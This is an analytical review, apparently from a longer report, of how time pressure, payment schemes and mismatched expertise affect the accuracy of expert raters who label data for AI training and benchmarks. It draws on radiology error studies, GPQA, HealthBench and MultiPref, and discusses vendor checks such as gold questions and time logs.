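Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoid the counting problem by calculating errors per 1,000 scans. Their data cover 643 errors by specialists in brain and spine imaging at one American hospital between 2014 and 2020. The rate was about 2.3 times as high on shifts of 67 to 90 scans (3.03) as on shifts of up to 19 (1.34). (The paper gives this as "226% higher", but the increase is 126%.) A nine-hour shift would allow 28 minutes per scan with 19 scans and eight minutes with 67.

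The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the researchers chose the boundaries between groups to separate the error rates as clearly as possible. They also did not adjust for shift length or scan difficulty. Ignoring difficulty could instead understate the difference, since radiologists may get through 80 scans in a day only when many of them are simple. The review process caught only some of the errors, so the true rates were higher at every volume.

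*Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of errors at a large academic hospital, shows how misleading reading times can be. It examined several possible causes at once and found that errors were associated with higher shift volume (odds ratio 1.27) but also with longer reading times (odds ratio 1.18), as Medical Xpress (2023) reports. Rather than extra reading time causing errors, it is more likely that difficult scans take longer and also cause more mistakes.

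The same problem affects a smaller study in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*. Radiologists averaged 25.8 minutes per scan on 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans, a difference that was not significant. If the scans with discrepancies were harder, they may have needed more than 25.8 minutes. For the same reason, completion time alone is a poor warning sign for a vendor checking its raters.

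*Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) reports no significant link between workload and accuracy (p = 0.136). The study covered 48 radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, at an Australian hospital where they also write a first opinion for the emergency department. It compared 1,152 of these opinions with the radiologists' later reports. Accuracy was always below 85% in hours when the department averaged more than seven X-ray examinations, but this is weak evidence of a threshold because median accuracy across all hours was 84.9%.

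The lack of a clear link is little evidence of how hurrying affects an individual, because workload was measured as examinations for the whole department. It rose by almost half from the night shift to the day shift, and by almost half again from the day shift to the evening shift. But the number of radiographers went from one to two to three, so each person was probably no busier in the evening than at night. The accuracy score also counted a missing opinion as a failure, so it doesn't separate skipped work from bad work.

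Long shifts add fatigue to time pressure, and records seldom separate the two. In an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, described in *Fatigue in radiology*, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Their score, the chance of rating a random broken bone as more suspicious than a random healthy one, fell from 0.885 to 0.852. At another hospital, night reports needed fewer corrections than day reports, according to *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, but the difference was not statistically significant. The night staff wrote 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and had a mandatory 24 hours of rest before their shift, so either the slower pace or the rest could explain the difference.

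Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports that errors in reading CT scans of the body rise substantially above 20 cases a day. He also reports negligible effects on errors where researchers studied changes such as different hours, fewer interruptions and less pressure to keep up the pace. This counts against the largest estimates from busy shifts, because reducing workload should help if it causes many errors. The double-speed experiment remains the better evidence that a large cut in time harms expert work, because the researchers controlled the speed.

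### When faster labelling does little harm

Crowdsourcing researchers have deliberately made people work too fast and still got good labels. *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (Krishna, Hata and colleagues, 2016) showed workers a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. People working at their own pace took 1.7 seconds per image.

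At this speed people missed some dogs, and they pressed the key about 0.4 seconds late, when several more images had already gone by. The researchers showed each worker the images in a different random order, used the typical delay to estimate which image each press referred to, and combined the estimates. Many workers pressed the key for the same dog image, while the images that followed it differed from worker to worker.

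With five workers, 97% of the images the method selected were correct, the same as with three workers at their own pace, and the total working time per image fell from 5.1 seconds to half a second. The method selected only 81% of the images it should have, compared with 96% at normal speed. With ten workers, it again selected 96%, in a fifth of the original time.

The method works because workers make different errors, which largely cancel out. But workers made some of the same errors: 72% of the images that the method missed were also unusual examples of their category. A lab that buys one physician's judgement per comparison has no others to combine it with.

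A time limit can even improve individual judgements. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search query. Limiting the time per document did not reduce the quality of their answers, judged against those of trained assessors, and quality was highest with a limit of 25 to 30 seconds. Skimming is often enough to see what a document is about, and a deadline may help people stay focused.

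In these experiments the researchers set the pace. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who sped up by themselves while labelling 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative or neutral, with two further labels for mixed and unclear cases. The median gap between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement also fell, from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. (Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect.)

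The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had already levelled off. They had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others. The early gain in speed may simply have come from practice.

Agreement was higher when the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students were less engaged in the later batches, when university deadlines spread the work over more days. Two of the three also began to give longer runs of the same label.

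Near-perfect agreement on tweets labelled within a minute might also mean that the students were conferring, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software. The study measures agreement, not accuracy, so it can't show whether the slower labels were more often right. The finding is still a good reason not to assume every fast rater is careless.

### Five minutes to check an answer

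Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Experts wrote the questions with answers and rationales, and other experts reviewed them. Under the instructions, reviewers did not have to fully verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is little time for a question that requires searching the chemistry literature.

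FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, later checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers. The benchmark's team then put the figure at about 18%. The estimates differ partly because it is hard to say what counts as wrong at the edge of a field, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

The time limit may not be the main cause. The benchmark accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, which favours questions with faulty answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have the wrong official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive. Nearly all of the faulty ones survive too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. If 48 of the 50 survive, the final set has 238 questions, and this filter has raised the error rate from 5%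 to about 20% before any reviewer sees them.

Careful review was the main chance to remove these faulty questions, so the time limit probably worsened the effect of the selection. Nobody compared reviewers with and without the limit, so how much it contributed is unknown.

The answers in this benchmark are used for testing, not training. But vendors also pay experts to write training questions that a model gets wrong, so the same selection could put faulty answers into training sets. The audit did not measure whether this happens.

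### Paying by the task or by the hour

Paying per comparison can create time pressure even without a timer. Suppose a physician earns $60 for each comparison. Cutting the time spent on each from 20 minutes to ten raises the physician's pay from $180 to $360 an hour, but lowers accuracy from 85% to 77% on the curve above. The physician gets the extra money immediately, even if the vendor never detects the extra errors.

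Hourly pay removes this incentive, but a vendor can still set a target time, as Mercor did, and drop people who miss it. Hourly pay also gives raters no reason to use the extra minutes well.

Paying more does not reliably make people more careful. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, varied the pay for simple tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. People who earned more did more work, but not better work. The unit of payment did affect quality. In a word-search task, people paid per completed puzzle did better work for less money than people paid per word found. The unit of payment therefore needs to include the part of the job that people are tempted to skip. For a medical comparison, that might mean paying for a choice that comes with a source for the disputed fact.

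In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for accurate work. The bonuses improved quality only on tasks where more effort produces better results, such as proofreading.

The threat of losing pay can also slow people down. Krishna and colleagues note that crowdsourcing platforms often refuse to pay for wrong answers, and that workers respond by examining even easy items carefully. This requires the buyer to know which answers are wrong, and a lab often can't tell whether an expert label is wrong. None of these experiments compared hourly pay with pay per label for specialists.

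### Which tasks suffer most from haste

Haste does more damage when the rater has to search for the decisive detail. In an analysis of 254 errors by neuroradiologists, about three quarters were failures to notice something visible, and the rest were misinterpretations. The failures to notice were associated with faster reading, while misinterpretations were more common among radiologists with five years' experience or less. A hurried expert may therefore miss a finding they would have interpreted correctly.

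Confirming that something is absent is especially slow. When Krishna and colleagues showed workers each image for a tenth of a second and asked them to press a key for those without a dog, the workers caught only 31% of them, compared with 94% when the target was a dog. They needed half a second per image to reach 90%. A dog tends to catch the eye, but workers have to look over the whole image to be sure there isn't one.

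Judging an expert answer often involves the same kind of search. A rater can see within seconds that an answer is polite and well organised, but has to check every claim to conclude that it contains no dangerous error. Longer answers take more time to check, so a fixed time limit per comparison reduces checking most for long answers.

Time pressure harms tasks that depend on outside facts in a different way, because looking something up takes a minimum amount of time. A physician who remembers the apixaban rule only has to notice the patient's age and weight, but one who half remembers it has to open the prescribing information, and a two-minute limit may not leave enough time for that.

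## What happens when raters judge work outside their field

Even plenty of time may not help a rater who doesn't know the subject. The clearest evidence comes from GPQA, a 2023 test of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web.

### Thirty-five minutes and the whole web

Experts answered 65% of questions in their own field correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access and advanced training in other fields answered 34% correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

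Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 34% therefore corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and 65% to knowing about 53%.

The non-experts had both time and motivation. David Rein, GPQA's lead author, wrote in a post on an NYU blog that they spent more than 35 minutes on the average question, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. In his rough budget for the project, Rein allowed 15 minutes for an expert's attempt. If that is about right, the experts scored nearly twice as high in less than half the time.

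Looking up an answer takes knowledge of the field as well as time. A chemist with a genetics question has to guess which term to search for, then decide whether a page describes the same situation as the question. If two sources conflict, the chemist may have no way to choose between them. Another ten minutes of searching turns up more pages that the chemist has the same trouble judging.

The gap is probably smaller in ordinary labelling work, because GPQA's writers deliberately chose questions that defeat a search. Anyone can find the apixaban rule in the prescribing information. But faulty questions also hold down the experts' score, and Rein expected up to about a third of the questions to contain mistakes. In a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert later described a slip of their own. Discounting those slips raises the experts' 65%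 to 74%. (Artificial Analysis attaches the 65% to a subset of 198 questions, but Rein's post makes clear that it covers every question the team collected.)

Judging answers also differs from answering a question because a rater who compares two finished answers can see where they differ and check those points. In the apixaban example, the answers recommend 2.5 and 5 milligrams, so even a dermatologist knows to look up the dose. If both recommended 5 milligrams, nothing would draw the dermatologist's attention to the dose. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can also persuade a rater who would have stayed unsure without it.

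Guessing succeeds more often in a comparison, since a random pick is right half the time. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest would pick the better of two answers 56% of the time, and someone who knows 53% would do so 77% of the time. These figures are only arithmetic, because GPQA did not test people as judges, but they suggest that the 65% accuracy of the generalists in the invented medical project would be high for questions this hard.

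Models now score higher than the people did. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on the 198-question subset, according to Artificial Analysis. A rater outside the field may therefore be checking the work of a system that can answer the question far better than the rater can.

### Eye doctors and prostate pathologists

A vendor that runs out of retina specialists would probably turn to other eye doctors next. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared these two groups in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists and three general ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina for the severity of diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. The three specialists then discussed the photographs they had graded differently until they agreed, and their consensus became the answer key.

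Working alone, the specialists caught 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse, and the ophthalmologists caught 74.9% to 76.4%. The specialists averaged 77.0% and the ophthalmologists 75.5%, a difference of about three photographs, since only 210 of the gradable photographs showed disease that severe. But two of the ophthalmologists raised false alarms on 2.1% and 2.5% of the other photographs, while every specialist did so on less than 1%.

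Even this small advantage may be overstated, because the specialists helped write the answer key, and people tend to agree with an official answer they voted on.

The errors help explain why the groups were so close. A specialist reviewed 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In another 20%, the disagreement was over whether a mark was disease or an artifact, such as dust on the lens. Missing a microaneurysm is mostly a failure of attention, and specialists working alone missed things too.

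General pathologists seem to lose more accuracy when they grade prostate cancer. The Gleason system grades a tumour by how abnormal its glands look under a microscope, and doctors use the grade to help choose treatment. In *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring* (Nagpal, Foote and colleagues, 2019), 29 general pathologists sorted slides from 331 patients into four grade groups. Specialists in urological pathology set the answer key, and the general pathologists matched it on 61% of the slides on average, with individual scores ranging from 31% to 74%.

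The generalists' 61% was measured against a key that reflects more work as well as more expertise. At least three pathologists reviewed every slide before a specialist settled the grade with their comments available. The team also left out 20 patients for whom the specialist could not reach a confident diagnosis. Nobody measured how often a single specialist working alone would have matched the key, so we can't assume specialists would score 100%. Krause and colleagues did measure this for retinas, and their specialists missed about a fifth to a quarter of the serious cases.

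Nagpal and colleagues also compared the grades with a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion, which was whether each patient's cancer later returned or progressed. They computed a c-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who got worse sooner had received the higher grade, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The specialists' grades scored 0.69 and the general pathologists' 0.63. This difference favours expertise, as in earlier studies, but the 95% confidence intervals in the study's 2018 preprint largely overlap (0.58 to 0.78 for the specialists and 0.52 to 0.73 for the general pathologists).

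### When the right specialists disagree

Even if a vendor sends every task to someone in the right specialty, the labels may still depend on which specialist was free. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, studied 11 intensive-care consultants at one hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant read the same 60 records, which listed six measurements such as heart rate and drug doses. They rated how ill each patient was from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), a kind of judgement intensive-care doctors make every day.

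One consultant put 2 of the 60 records in the middle category and 6 in the most severe, while another put 22 in the middle and 1 in the most severe. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another hospital's database. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255. Some of this disagreement may come from training on just 60 examples, which can make a model unreliable, but the consultants' different standards clearly contributed too.

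The six measurements may have been too little to go on, but more material and more time do not remove the problem. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test built from realistic professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on the average comparison, and a vendor could hardly offer better conditions for preference labels, yet they agreed with each other 71% of the time.

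Raters agree more when the question is narrower. In *MKA* (2026), another test of professional work, raters with the right background agreed 99.8% of the time on whether a result met specific requirements, such as a computed value being within a stated tolerance. Agreement varies similarly in studies of medical chatbots. In *Evaluating the First CE-Marked LLM-Based Chatbot for Evidence-Based Neurology*, raters who checked a neurology chatbot's answers to 130 questions reached a kappa of 0.95. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, raters from several health professions graded answers about medicines for qualities such as safety and accuracy, and reached a kappa of 0.111. Most of their grades were at or near the top of the scale, which lowers kappa, but that can't explain all of the difference between the two studies.

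### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the largest public record of physicians judging chatbot answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar Chinese benchmark. To test the automatic grader, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether specific answers met specific criteria.

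*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who gave verdicts at random in that proportion would split on about 35%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a kappa of just under 0.4. The original HealthBench paper reports lower raw agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts equal weight.

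The public data don't show whether matching each physician to the right specialty would have helped, because they identify physicians only by an anonymous code. Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the subjects of the cases that person had graded, and on average only 42% of a physician's cases fell within the inferred specialty. They found no sign that grading within that specialty changed the rate of disagreement, but they warn that the test was too weak to rule out a real effect. Even a strong test would only have shown whether matched physicians agree more, and a lab wants to know whether they are right more often.

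The analysis identifies one cause of disagreement that a lab could fix. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information that somebody could have supplied, such as the patient's other medicines, compared with 13.2% where nothing was missing. Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference, with a split rate of 13.4%. Leaving the woman's weight out of the apixaban question, for example, would make cardiologists disagree about a case they would otherwise agree on. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

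### Crowdworkers and experts on the same answers

Few of the studies above involve preference labels. MultiPref is a public dataset of such labels, covering 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts recorded which answer they preferred in each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on the data, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant domain.

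Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked how much it matters whether a lab hires crowdworkers or experts. Each group had two people, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two members of each group agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and on 14.4% one group preferred an answer while the other called a tie.

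These 2,885 comparisons are probably easier than the rest, since both pairs had to agree internally. Across the full dataset, the experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons, so any figure for the whole dataset depends on how the analyst turns a split pair into a single label. Jha's estimates of how often the groups name opposite winners range from 2.5% to 29.8%. Some splits are trivial, as when one person sees a slight advantage and another sees a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) set aside comparisons on which all four raters had at most a slight preference, and still counted real disagreement on about 39%.

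Still, the six models ranked in the same order whether Jha used the experts' labels or the crowdworkers'. This can happen because reversals cancel out. Suppose a model wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons under the experts' labels. If the crowdworkers reverse 46 of its wins and 46 of its losses, 92 labels change but the model still has 500 wins.

The stable ranking was partly luck. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 percentage points apart, and Jha calculates that changing the group had a 38% chance of swapping them. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance that at least one would move is 86%. A lab that trains on preference labels uses each label separately, so it can't assume that reversals which cancel out in a ranking are harmless in training.

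Jha then had three AI models judge a sample of the same comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A lab that validates an AI judge by its agreement with humans would therefore get a higher score if those humans were crowdworkers rather than experts. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's preferences from their training data, but did not test this. The gap was smallest for the judge whose choices were most consistent when the order of the answers changed.

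### What disagreement leaves open

MultiPref has no answer key, so the 9.2% measures how often experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners, not how often crowdworkers were wrong. Suppose that one answer is better in each of those 265 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, the experts would be more accurate across all 2,885 comparisons by 9.2 percentage points if they were right every time and by 5.5 points if they were right in 80% of the 265. If they were right in half, the two groups would be equally accurate. Even the 9.2-point lead is less than half of the 20-point gap between physicians and generalists in the invented project.

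Disagreement between two experts is just as hard to interpret. The 71% agreement in GDPval could come from two graders who are each right about 82% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, or from one who is always right and another who is right 71% of the time. It could also come from two excellent professionals who care about different things, such as thoroughness and brevity. Experts can also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists saw the same breast biopsies twice, and for one borderline diagnosis they repeated their earlier reading only 53% of the time.

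Agreement can also mislead. If two dermatologists judging cardiology answers each choose the longer one nine times in ten, they will agree 82% of the time without knowing any cardiology. Experts can also agree on a flawed item. One GPQA question about quantum computing misused a term and had an error in a formula, but a physicist could still work out which option the writer intended. Scoring individual raters without an answer key has the same problem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters from the labels themselves and found that most were reliable and a minority were weaker. A lone specialist who is right but often disagrees with the other raters could be counted among the weaker ones.

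Finding out who is right requires evidence from outside the labels. For Nagpal and colleagues, that evidence was their patients' later health. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used treatment guidelines to check HealthBench Professional, a related set of grading criteria. The paper classified 1,135 criteria with the help of a language model and set aside 150 that were not clinical. A guideline supported 881 of the other 985, or about 89%, and contradicted 28. Another 67 had no support in the guideline they referred to, which does not necessarily make them wrong. This check works for a question like the apixaban dose, where an authoritative document gives the answer, but it would not show which of two sound explanations a patient would find clearer.

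### What raters use in place of knowledge

A rater who can't judge the substance of an answer still has to rate it, and may rely on surface cues. The best evidence on this concerns images, not text. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that tracked where people look on a scan. Novices spend more time on parts that stand out but don't matter, such as the heart when the task is to find a nodule in the lungs. Experts look at the relevant areas sooner. In one study, junior trainees found high-contrast lesions on CT scans about as well as senior radiologists did, but missed more of the faint ones.

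Something similar probably happens with text. A dermatologist would notice if a chatbot recommended 500 milligrams of apixaban, but could easily miss the difference between 2.5 and 5. Length is an especially poor substitute for knowledge here, because experts tend to be brief. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of chatbots on women's health, the clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words and typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long, so a rater who rewards length would usually score the clinicians lower.

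Following a cue can be worse than guessing. Suppose the rater who knows the better answer in 12% of cases picks the longer one in the rest. If the longer answer is better in only 40% of those, overall accuracy is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.4, or about 47%. Tossing a coin in those cases would give 56%, and it would avoid the systematic mistakes that come from always favoring the longer answer.

Raters can also check only the parts they understand, as GlobalLogic's rule against skipping required its workers to do. This favours answers whose mistakes are in the parts the rater can't assess. If answer A has a clumsy sentence and answer B gives the wrong dose, a rater who can assess only the writing will choose B, even after checking carefully.

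Searching works best when the rater knows what to look for and can recognise a reliable source. A generalist with 20 minutes could well get the apixaban comparison right. The same 20 minutes would help much less with choosing between two chemotherapy regimens for a patient with several other illnesses, because the rater would have to weigh trials against each other. A lab therefore can't apply one accuracy figure for "generalists with web access" to all its medical tasks.

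### Degrees and job titles

Vendors usually match people to tasks by credentials, because degrees and licences are easy to check. Waite and colleagues point out that people in medicine also infer a radiologist's expertise from rank, training and years of experience, and rarely measure it. All 29 pathologists in the Gleason study were board-certified, but their accuracy ranged from 31% to 74%. Luck accounts for some of that range, because some of them graded only part of the slides, but accuracy still ranged from 53% to 73% among the ten who graded every slide.

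Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Waite and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in the crowded pictures of a children's book. Their skill at searching X-rays did not carry over to another kind of visual search. Rein observes that even two experts in the same subfield may know different things.

Researchers on medical reasoning use the term "case specificity" for a related finding, that how well a doctor handles one case poorly predicts how well they will handle the next. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80% of the variation in errors arose at the level of the individual question. In HealthBench, consistent differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while about 82% came from neither the physician's general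 habits nor the criterion. If preference labelling works the same way, a vendor would learn fairly little from knowing that a rater is a good cardiologist in general, and more from knowing whether they regularly prescribe apixaban.

Relevant training does seem to help. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a study of how people assess damaged skin around wounds, agreement was higher among raters who had plenty of relevant education and were fairly confident. But general medical training may not be enough, even for a task that sounds basic. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a study in which clinical annotators tried to identify pneumonia from written chest X-ray reports and agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.085.

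Published projects often use the word "expert" loosely. WHBench's panel for women's health included orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training as well as gynaecologists and fertility nurses. The developers of the Aloe medical models recruited physicians from a mailing list of 13,000 doctors registered in Spain and asked for people with at least five years of practice. *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* explains that they did not store anyone's specialty or experience, to protect the doctors' privacy. The questions came from patients and were about general medicine, so the mismatch may have been small. But without records of specialty, nobody can compare the cardiologists' answers on heart questions with the dermatologists'.

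## How labs and vendors detect raters working outside their expertise

Vendors can check raters before, during, and after labeling. Many of the usual checks measure how careful a rater is, so a careful dermatologist can pass them and still choose the wrong dose of the blood thinner apixaban.

### Screening before the work begins

Checking credentials is the cheapest way to screen raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for an open dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Two vendors recruited more than 6,400 raters. Scale AI required its raters to have a degree in a relevant subject to judge science and engineering tasks, and work experience as software engineers to judge code. Translated, which supplied raters for languages other than English, required fluency.

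These rules keep out people with no scientific training. But the dataset groups science, technology, engineering and mathematics into one category, and the paper doesn't say whether Scale AI kept chemists from working on astrophysics.

An identity check can confirm that a medical licence belongs to the applicant, but the vendor has to repeat the check to find out who is using the account a month later. An interview with an AI system, like the one Mercor gives applicants, tests whether someone can talk about the field, and a person who has never practised cardiology would probably struggle with the follow-up questions. But an interview covers only a few topics, and doctors who handle one case well may handle the next badly. An applicant can also read answers off a chatbot.

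Testing applicants on sample work is closer to the job. To choose raters for InstructGPT, announced in 2022, OpenAI had applicants flag sensitive content, rank model answers and write replies to sensitive prompts. It looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and ranking. This tested judgement on sensitive topics, so a dermatologist was as likely to pass as a cardiologist. Coyne sees tests against the designers' own labels as a sign that raters are there to extend the designers' views. Such a test works for questions of medical fact only if the designers know the medicine.

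### Skip buttons and notes

Once work starts, the simplest check is to let raters say they don't know. NVIDIA's instructions told raters to flag certain tasks and leave them unrated. Raters outside the coding group had to flag tasks that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. All raters had to flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the apixaban question would have gone unrated. This rule avoids bad medical labels by excluding requests for medical advice from rating. The published list has no flag for a scientist who receives a question from an unfamiliar science.

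A skip button only helps when raters notice that a question is outside their expertise. A dermatologist who has never heard of the dosing rule sees an ordinary question about a common tablet and answers it. Raters also need permission to skip, which GlobalLogic's raters largely lost, and a reason to do it, since someone who earns $60 per comparison loses money on every skip.

A low skip rate can suggest that a rater is working outside their expertise. If 30% of a project's tasks are about heart drugs and a dermatologist never skips one, a manager has good reason to check that person's cardiology labels. A note from the rater such as "I don't know this field" is a more direct warning, but it only helps if the vendor stores it with the label and somebody reads it.

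### Time logs

Labelling platforms usually record how long each task takes. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 23,000 judgements by crowdworkers in India and the United States, who decided whether a web address matched a name in a news article. The quickest and slowest answers were the least accurate. In the US group, answers that took between 80 seconds and 25 minutes were more accurate than the rest.

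The pattern was much less clear for individual questions. Among 13 correct matches with more than ten judgements each, people who took longer were clearly more accurate on three and clearly less accurate on two. The other eight showed no strong link. For an easy name, "Switzerland", the best answers in the Indian group took between 5 and 20 seconds, so a rule that rejected everything under 80 seconds would have discarded them.

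Venanzi and colleagues estimated a separate window of completion times for each task and gave little weight to workers whose times often fell outside these windows. Combining this with estimates of each worker's accuracy made the final labels up to 11% more accurate than those from rival methods.

The method assumes that people who make a genuine attempt will finish within the window. Raters working outside their expertise often make a genuine attempt and still get the answer wrong, as the non-experts did on GPQA. Time logs can expose someone who clicks through tasks or leaves the browser open while away, but on cardiology tasks a diligent dermatologist's log may look much like a cardiologist's.

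Task order might help labs and vendors distinguish fatigue from lack of expertise. *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an ordinary worker's attention rises at first and then falls as they complete more tasks. If a rater's accuracy does fall during a session, tiredness is a likelier cause than lack of expertise, because a gap in knowledge, such as a dermatologist not knowing a dosing rule, would be present from the first task.

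### How many gold questions it takes

Gold questions test knowledge more directly, provided that they come from the field in doubt. Suppose a vendor wants to know whether a rater is right 85% of the time, like the physicians in the invented project, or 65% of the time, like the generalists. The vendor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a physician and wants an 80% chance of catching a generalist. The number of gold questions needed is roughly

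n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.85 − 0.65)]² ≈ 25,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. In practice the vendor has to pick a whole number of mistakes as the cut-off. Flagging everyone who gets seven or more of the 25 wrong would catch 83% of generalists and wrongly flag 7% of physicians.

If 5% of tasks are gold, a rater has to do 500 tasks to see 25 gold ones. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 170 hours, or 17 weeks for a physician who works ten hours a week. On a six-week contract, the same physician would do only 180 tasks, nine of them gold. Flagging everyone who makes four or more mistakes on those nine catches only 39% of generalists.

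All 25 gold questions also have to be about the same field. If 30% of gold questions are about cardiology, the same share as among ordinary questions, a rater would need to complete about 1,670 tasks, or 556 hours of work, to see 25 gold questions on cardiology.

Many raters never do that much work. Each comparison in NVIDIA's dataset had three to five raters, so the average rater gave about 19 to 32 labels, not counting any the team discarded. If 5% of the questions had been gold questions, the average rater would have seen one or two of them.

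Even with 25 questions, many of the flagged raters can be qualified when most raters are. If 10 out of 100 raters are unqualified, the seven-mistake rule flags about eight of them and six qualified ones. A vendor that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose scarce specialists.

The vendor could instead give all 25 questions at the start. This takes a physician a little over eight hours and costs $1,500 at $180 an hour. But applicants know they are being tested, and may take more care or get more help than they will later.

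### Who writes the gold questions

Writing gold questions for cardiology takes a cardiologist away from ordinary labelling, and the official answers may still be wrong. The Humanity's Last Exam team estimated that 18% of its own chemistry and biology answers were faulty. At that error rate, physicians would score 72% on average instead of 85%, and generalists 60% instead of 65%. The gap shrinks because a rater who picks the wrong answer sometimes matches a wrong official answer. Telling the groups apart would then take about 80 questions.

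Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold question for testing raters looks like an ordinary task and has an answer that is certain. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred. With too few, raters may be able to recognise them and game the test. In an experiment with 90 people recruited through the website Prolific, they used both realistic comparisons with clear answers and obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Mistakes on the realistic comparisons were a better sign of poor work on the other tasks than mistakes on the attention checks.

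To find clear questions with little effort, Liu and colleagues chose the comparisons on which an existing reward model was most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

These questions suit a test of effort, which the paper's theory covers. In the theory, raters choose how hard to work, and a bonus for passing the test gives them a reason to work hard. But they work only hard enough to be fairly likely to pass, so adding gold questions improves the test far more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

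A bonus can't give a dermatologist knowledge of cardiology. If a vendor tests raters with comparisons that are easy for a reward model, dermatologists may well pass along with cardiologists. To find a mismatch, the vendor needs questions that cardiologists reliably get right and other doctors often get wrong. The vendor could use a reward model to find candidates, but cardiologists would have to confirm the answers.

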